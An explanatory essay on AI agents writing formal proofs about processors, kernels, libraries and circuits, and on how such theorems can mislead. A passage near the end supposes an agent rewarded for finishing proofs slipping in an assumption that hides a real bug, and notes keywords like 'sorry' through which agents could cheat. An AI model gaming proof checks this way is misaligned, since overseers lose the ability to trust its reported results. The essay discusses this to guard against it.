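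The core therefore has to detect when it has loaded a value too early. If an earlier load's address turns out to match that of a later load that already has its value, the core marks the later load. When the marked load reaches the front of the queue, the core discards it and everything after it.

The specification, which Kang and four other researchers published in 2019, explains such results without any out-of-order execution. It treats memory as a list of every write so far, and within limits, a load may read an older entry. In the example, the second core reads the new entry for y and the original value of x. A core may promise a write, which puts the write on the list before the core reaches the store instruction. The core may make such a promise only if it could still keep all its promises when running alone.

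With A ⊑ B standing for "A refines B", the theorem is that, for every number of cores n,

n · Core + Memory ⊑ ISA.

It holds for every program, however long it runs.

### Splitting the proof at a simpler core

A direct proof would have to follow instructions out of order inside every core while the other cores changed the memory. Lee and Kang avoid this by specifying an imaginary in-order core. It executes one instruction at a time, but it also has a buffer for stores that have not yet reached memory and a list of the memory values it has seen. The proof then splits into two parts:

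Core ⊑ In-order core

n · In-order core + Memory ⊑ ISA

The upper line involves a single out-of-order core, while the lower line involves many simple cores. The proof language, Fjfj, allows the two to be combined.

In the proof of the upper line, the in-order core executes each instruction only when the real core retires it (makes its result final). If the real core computes instruction 3 first, then 1, then 2, it still retires them in the order 1, 2, 3, and the in-order core executes them in that order. The proof has to show that instruction 3, though computed early, used the same inputs it would have used at retirement.

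For a load, the proof must show that the value is still available when the load retires. The value may come from an older unfinished store, the store buffer or the list of values seen in memory. As the older store retires and then reaches memory, the value moves from one place to the next, but the in-order core can always read it.

An in-order core executes a store before sending it to memory, but the ISA specification puts a promised write in memory before executing the store. The specification therefore falls behind the core. The proof records the steps the specification still has to replay, and the specification catches up when the core's store buffer is empty. The buffer must be empty before the core can communicate with an external device.

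The in-order core's specification also lets it request any address at any time. This is necessary because, after a wrong guess, the real core may load from an address that the program would never have used, and the in-order core has to be able to make the same request. This freedom makes the proof possible, but it also means that the theorem cannot rule out Spectre, because the specification allows loads whose addresses depend on a secret.

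### Speculation masks

When a core predicts a branch incorrectly, it has to discard every instruction that depended on the prediction. Information about those instructions is spread over several modules, such as the queue for memory operations and the units where instructions wait for their inputs. If one module discarded an instruction and another kept it, the core would behave incorrectly.

Lee and Kang give each unresolved branch a tag. Every later instruction carries a speculation mask, the set of tags for the branches it depends on. The table shows four instructions in program order.

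| Instruction | Mask at the start | After the guess for A proves right | After the guess for B proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| branch A | empty | empty | stays |
| add | A | empty | stays |
| branch B | A | empty | stays |
| load | A, B | B | discarded |

If a guess is right, each module removes the tag from every mask. If it is wrong, each module removes every instruction whose mask contains the tag. A module can do this without knowing where the instruction is in the other modules. An instruction can retire only when its mask is empty.

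Designers usually manage the tags in a separate module. Lee and Kang put them inside the reorder buffer, the queue that keeps unfinished instructions in program order, so they had to prove only once that the tags and the queue agree. The rest of the proof could rely on that result.

### What the agents wrote and what people checked

Lee and Kang designed the hardware, the specifications and the initial invariants. Agents wrote most of the proofs and helped implement and reorganise the design. The models Fable and Astra planned and coordinated the work, and Sonnet and Luna carried out the plans.

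Agents could change invariants and helper lemmas freely, because these do not affect what the final theorem means. They needed approval to change the agreed hardware design or a specification. When an agent added a program counter and instruction decoding to the 2019 specification, Lee and Kang had it record the original text next to each changed definition, then compared roughly 500 lines with the original by hand.

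One agent found a mistake in a human-written specification. This out-of-order specification is an intermediate step between the real core and the in-order core, and it keeps all unfinished instructions in one list. To keep it simple, Lee and Kang had left out the state of a load that is ready to go to memory but has not yet been sent. The agent noticed that the specification therefore lost information about the order of loads. It gave examples of behaviour that the in-order core does not allow and correctly proposed adding the state back.

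In another case, people had to correct how an agent specified atomic instructions. These instructions, which programs use for locks, read a value, change it and write it back as a single step. The agent extended the ISA specification so that an atomic write joined the memory list when the instruction executed, after all the core's earlier stores. But the real core can make such a write visible while an earlier store to a different address is still in the buffer. Lee and Kang suggested treating the write as a promise, as the specification already did for a related instruction, and the agent adapted that rule.

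Both mistakes would probably have been found anyway, because each made part of the proof impossible. The opposite mistake, an ISA specification that allows too much, would be more dangerous because it would make the proof easier and cause no error message. The 500 lines that people read therefore deserve more attention than the proof scripts, which they did not read.

People make mistakes in proofs too. Lee and Kang examined a 2017 argument about a similar multiprocessor. Other researchers had written it without a proof assistant, and its invariants were too weak to rule out a situation in which the hardware can complete an instruction but the specification cannot match the result. The 2017 theorem may still be true, but Rocq would not have accepted the argument.

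### What the multiprocessor proof leaves out

The theorem uses an abstract model of memory, so it does not cover caches. The core also lacks register renaming, which gives each new result its own storage so that instructions reusing the same register need not wait for each other. Unlike fast commercial cores, it cannot start several instructions in one cycle. Lee and Kang did not finish closing either gap, but they expect both to be manageable. Other researchers have already verified cache protocols, and one step of a wider core could correspond to several steps of the present one.

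The core supports RISC-V's basic and atomic instruction sets, except for loads and stores of single bytes or half-words. Those instruction sets do not include the privileged mode and page tables that seL4 needs. The proof does not cover timing. It also does not guarantee progress, so a core that stopped forever would satisfy the theorem.

Lee and Kang wrote the design in their own small language, which generates one version for Rocq and another for the Bluespec compiler. The theorem is about the Rocq version, so the translation has to be trusted. The resulting circuit passed the official RISC-V tests for the supported instructions. In two-core tests, it also showed the kinds of reordering that the design is meant to produce. These tests matter more than usual because they show that the core produces results as well as avoiding wrong ones.

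### An operating system in 102 days

Lee and Kang do not report how many hours the work took. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) gives a better measure of how the effort required has changed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved properties of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching, in 102 days, including the time they spent building the proof framework. If both worked full time every day, the total would be about seven person-months, compared with seL4's 11 person-years for a kernel of similar length.

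The comparison is rough, because the theorems differ and because Kaashoek and Zeldovich both had years of experience with proofs about systems. They also guided the agents, which ran on Claude Code, with instructions that totaled about three times the length of their paper. The proof development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code, which is about ten times the ratio in seL4's first proof. The researchers do not need to read those lines, since Rocq checks them.

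The proof's scope matters more here than its price. It applies to the finished binary, so it does not rely on the compiler. Its machine model includes eight cores, page tables, the TLB, interrupts, devices that write directly to memory, and power cuts. The proof also covers boot code and the assembly that switches between programs. The seL4 proof takes nearly all of these for granted.

The agents could handle this much detail partly because of separation logic, a way of writing proofs in which each function's proof mentions only the parts of the machine that the function controls. For example, a proof about code that holds a lock doesn't have to cover the other seven cores, as long as they respect the lock.

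One of the final theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the only text the system can print in reply is "hello world", apart from a few listed errors. The proof has to show that the kernel starts properly, loads the right program from disk, keeps it separate from others and passes its output to the console. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system prints anything, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can check this by running xv6.

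The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel, and one in the official Sail model of RISC-V, the specification behind the Ibex proof. seL4's confidentiality theorem shows, within its limits, that one program cannot learn another's secrets, but the xv6 proof does not.

### Whether the two proofs fit together

A proved kernel and a proved multiprocessor, both for RISC-V, do not fit together into a complete system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich assume that a core's stores reach memory in program order, but Lee and Kang's core may send stores to different addresses in any order, which the RISC-V specification they use allows.

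Suppose one core writes a message and then sets a flag to show that the message is ready. On the machine in the xv6 proof, any core that sees the flag set will also see the message, provided it performs its loads in order. On Lee and Kang's processor, another core may see the flag before the message unless the program includes an instruction that forces the order. xv6 may well contain the necessary instructions, but its proof does not show that they are enough.

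The mismatch is probably easier to repair than either proof was to write. Someone could prove xv6 again under the weaker rules or design a core that keeps stores in order. But mismatches like this make "verified for RISC-V" too imprecise for a buyer to know whether two proofs can be combined.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied agents to ordinary software on a much larger scale. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the 123 libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on vast numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

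A test of this kind already contains most of a specification, because it shows how to call the library and what must not happen. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team converted the tests automatically into formal statements. Claude then proved that the compiled code cannot fail in these ways on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proof is about 600,000 lines long for a binary with 18,000 RISC-V instructions.

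According to OpenNET, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These bugs are in the software, and because the proofs start from a model of a RISC-V machine, they could not have revealed a defect in an actual processor. Even though the theorem would remain true, another program could still overwrite the library's memory on a chip with a flaw like GhostWrite.

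The proofs also apply only to the RISC-V binaries, so anyone who runs the same libraries on an x86 PC needs another proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step, in which two companies used AI models guided by experts to prove how a complete Linux process behaves when it runs one x86 program. Leip notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V but far more common.

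A proved processor becomes more valuable as software proofs take less work. When seL4 was almost the only system with a proof down to the binary, most systems had so many software bugs that a rare processor bug hardly mattered. If hundreds of programs have such proofs, the processor becomes one of the likelier places for a remaining error, and all of those programs depend on it.

### Proofs about small circuits

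Agents can also prove that the building blocks of a processor are correct. *CircuitProver* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) translates designs from Chisel, the hardware language of Rocket and BOOM, into Lean and proves them there. It solved all 63 test tasks, of which 34 involve arithmetic and the rest involve control logic, memories and miscellaneous circuits. An ordinary agent without its special methods solved 58 (92.1%) and needed twice as many rounds on average.

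Each design has adjustable parameters, such as the width of its numbers, and the proof has to hold for every permitted value. A model checker normally proves one width at a time. A person would prove an adder correct by showing that a block which adds a few bits gives the right sum and carry, and then that any number of these blocks in a row do the same. CircuitProver saves general facts like this in a library, with notes on when to use them. The library made later proofs 16.3% shorter and cut the time they took by 23.2%.

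The most relevant part of the benchmark is a separate group of four circuits, the multipliers and dividers of Rocket and XiangShan. This kind of arithmetic is the largest gap in the Ibex proof and was the source of the Pentium bug. Multiplication is hard to verify with a model checker, but a proof assistant allows the use of ordinary algebra. It therefore makes sense to have an AI agent verify these circuits in Lean and to use a model checker for the pipeline, though someone would still have to combine the results.

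The scores come from the developers' own benchmark. Success with separate circuits also does not show that an agent could prove a whole core. Many of the bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex appeared only when several instructions interacted. CircuitProver's agent also writes the formal specification itself, from an English description. Yang and colleagues check specifications and translated designs by trying every input at small widths. This is a good test, but it could miss a mistake that occurs only at larger widths.

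### When the theorem is wrong

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that because proofs now take less work, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They point out that a valid proof can still prove the wrong property. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but their evidence comes largely from other people's research.

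In one example, a researcher gave an AI system a false step in a calculation: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The system translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem's assumption is impossible. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would correctly accept a proof of the false step.

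In one reported test, Claude had to write a formal model of etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several servers. It essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of a well-known paper. That model passed every check but had little in common with etcd's code. The formal models written by the leading AI systems in the test scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the actual program.

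A theorem about a processor could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent has to prove that every capability in a CHERI core is well formed. It cannot finish, so it assumes that no interrupt arrives while the core is waiting for memory. The proof now succeeds, but the assumption hides one of the bugs that the Oxford group found in CHERIoT-Ibex. An agent rewarded for finishing proofs has a reason to add such an assumption.

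Zheng and colleagues find the same weakness in AI tools that write assertions, the short properties engineers attach to a hardware design. An assertion has to be valid code, express the intended requirement, and refer to the right signals in the right clock cycle. Tools can easily check that the code is valid. But if every request must be answered within two cycles and the assertion applies only while some signal is on, the assertion will pass in any design where that signal stays off, even if requests go unanswered.

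Advertising can make a narrow theorem look broad. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a joint project with the security company Nethermind to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a program that executes RISC-V code and produces cryptographic evidence that it did so correctly. These "chips" are sets of equations, not hardware. A bug was later found in the system. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains that the verification work had established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

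### Making the theorem easier to trust

The simplest precaution is to settle the theorem's statement before the agents start. Lee and Kang did this with their approval rule. Yang and colleagues accept a proof only if the finished file contains none of four Lean keywords that could let an agent cheat, such as "sorry", which marks a missing step, and "axiom", which adds an unproved assumption.

People also need less time to check a theorem if it concerns something they can observe. To understand the "hello world" theorem, a reader needs the description of permitted output and the model of the machine, but not the specifications of individual kernel functions. If an agent wrote one of those specifications badly, the final proof would fail or the mistake would make no difference. Researchers found CakeML's contradictory assumption this way when they tried to connect the compiler to a processor,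 and the missing clause in Granite's contract was found the same way.

The machine model remains an assumption until someone proves that a processor conforms to it, but it can be tested in the meantime. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the real system on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. They also prefer a fixed translation program to an AI translation, because correcting one rule in the program corrects every future translation.

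The proof checker itself could contain a bug, and agents that write millions of lines have many more chances than people do to trigger it by accident. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their whole development from Rocq to Lean, so a false theorem would now have to pass two independently written checkers. But the move has its own risks. They found a bug in the tool that translates the Sail model into Lean, and if they had missed it, the second proof would have been about a slightly different machine.

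### Who pays

Most of the money for proofs about processors and their kernels has come from organisations that wanted a particular system. Rockwell Collins proved the AAMP7G's partitions to obtain an NSA certificate. HENSOLDT Cyber paid for the seL4 proof on RISC-V because it was building a RISC-V chip. The UK government backs COSMIC, which includes the proof for CVA6-CHERI. More recently, security companies and blockchain developers have also funded proofs, because a single error in their software can cost a lot of money.

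An open core is harder to finance this way. Every company that builds CVA6 into a product would benefit from a proof, even if somebody else paid for it, so each has a reason to wait. Lower costs help more than new sources of money would. A university group or a small non-profit company can afford a proof that takes two people a few months, but one that takes ten person-years usually needs funding from a government or a large customer.

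AI agents may help even more with maintaining proofs than with writing the first ones, because the fast open cores change constantly, and changes can break proofs. The first plan to add time protection to seL4 also failed because of broken proofs. Agents should be well suited to repairing proofs because the work is tedious and the proof checker can verify every repair.

The results so far leave out the core that seL4's users need most. Lee and Kang's processor has no page tables, Yang and colleagues prove separate circuits, and the other large proofs assume a correct processor. A proof of CVA6 would have to cover its address translation, caches and exceptions together, in a design written for speed and not for proof. xv6 was not written for proof either, but agents still managed the proof, which is the best reason to think that they could also handle an existing core.
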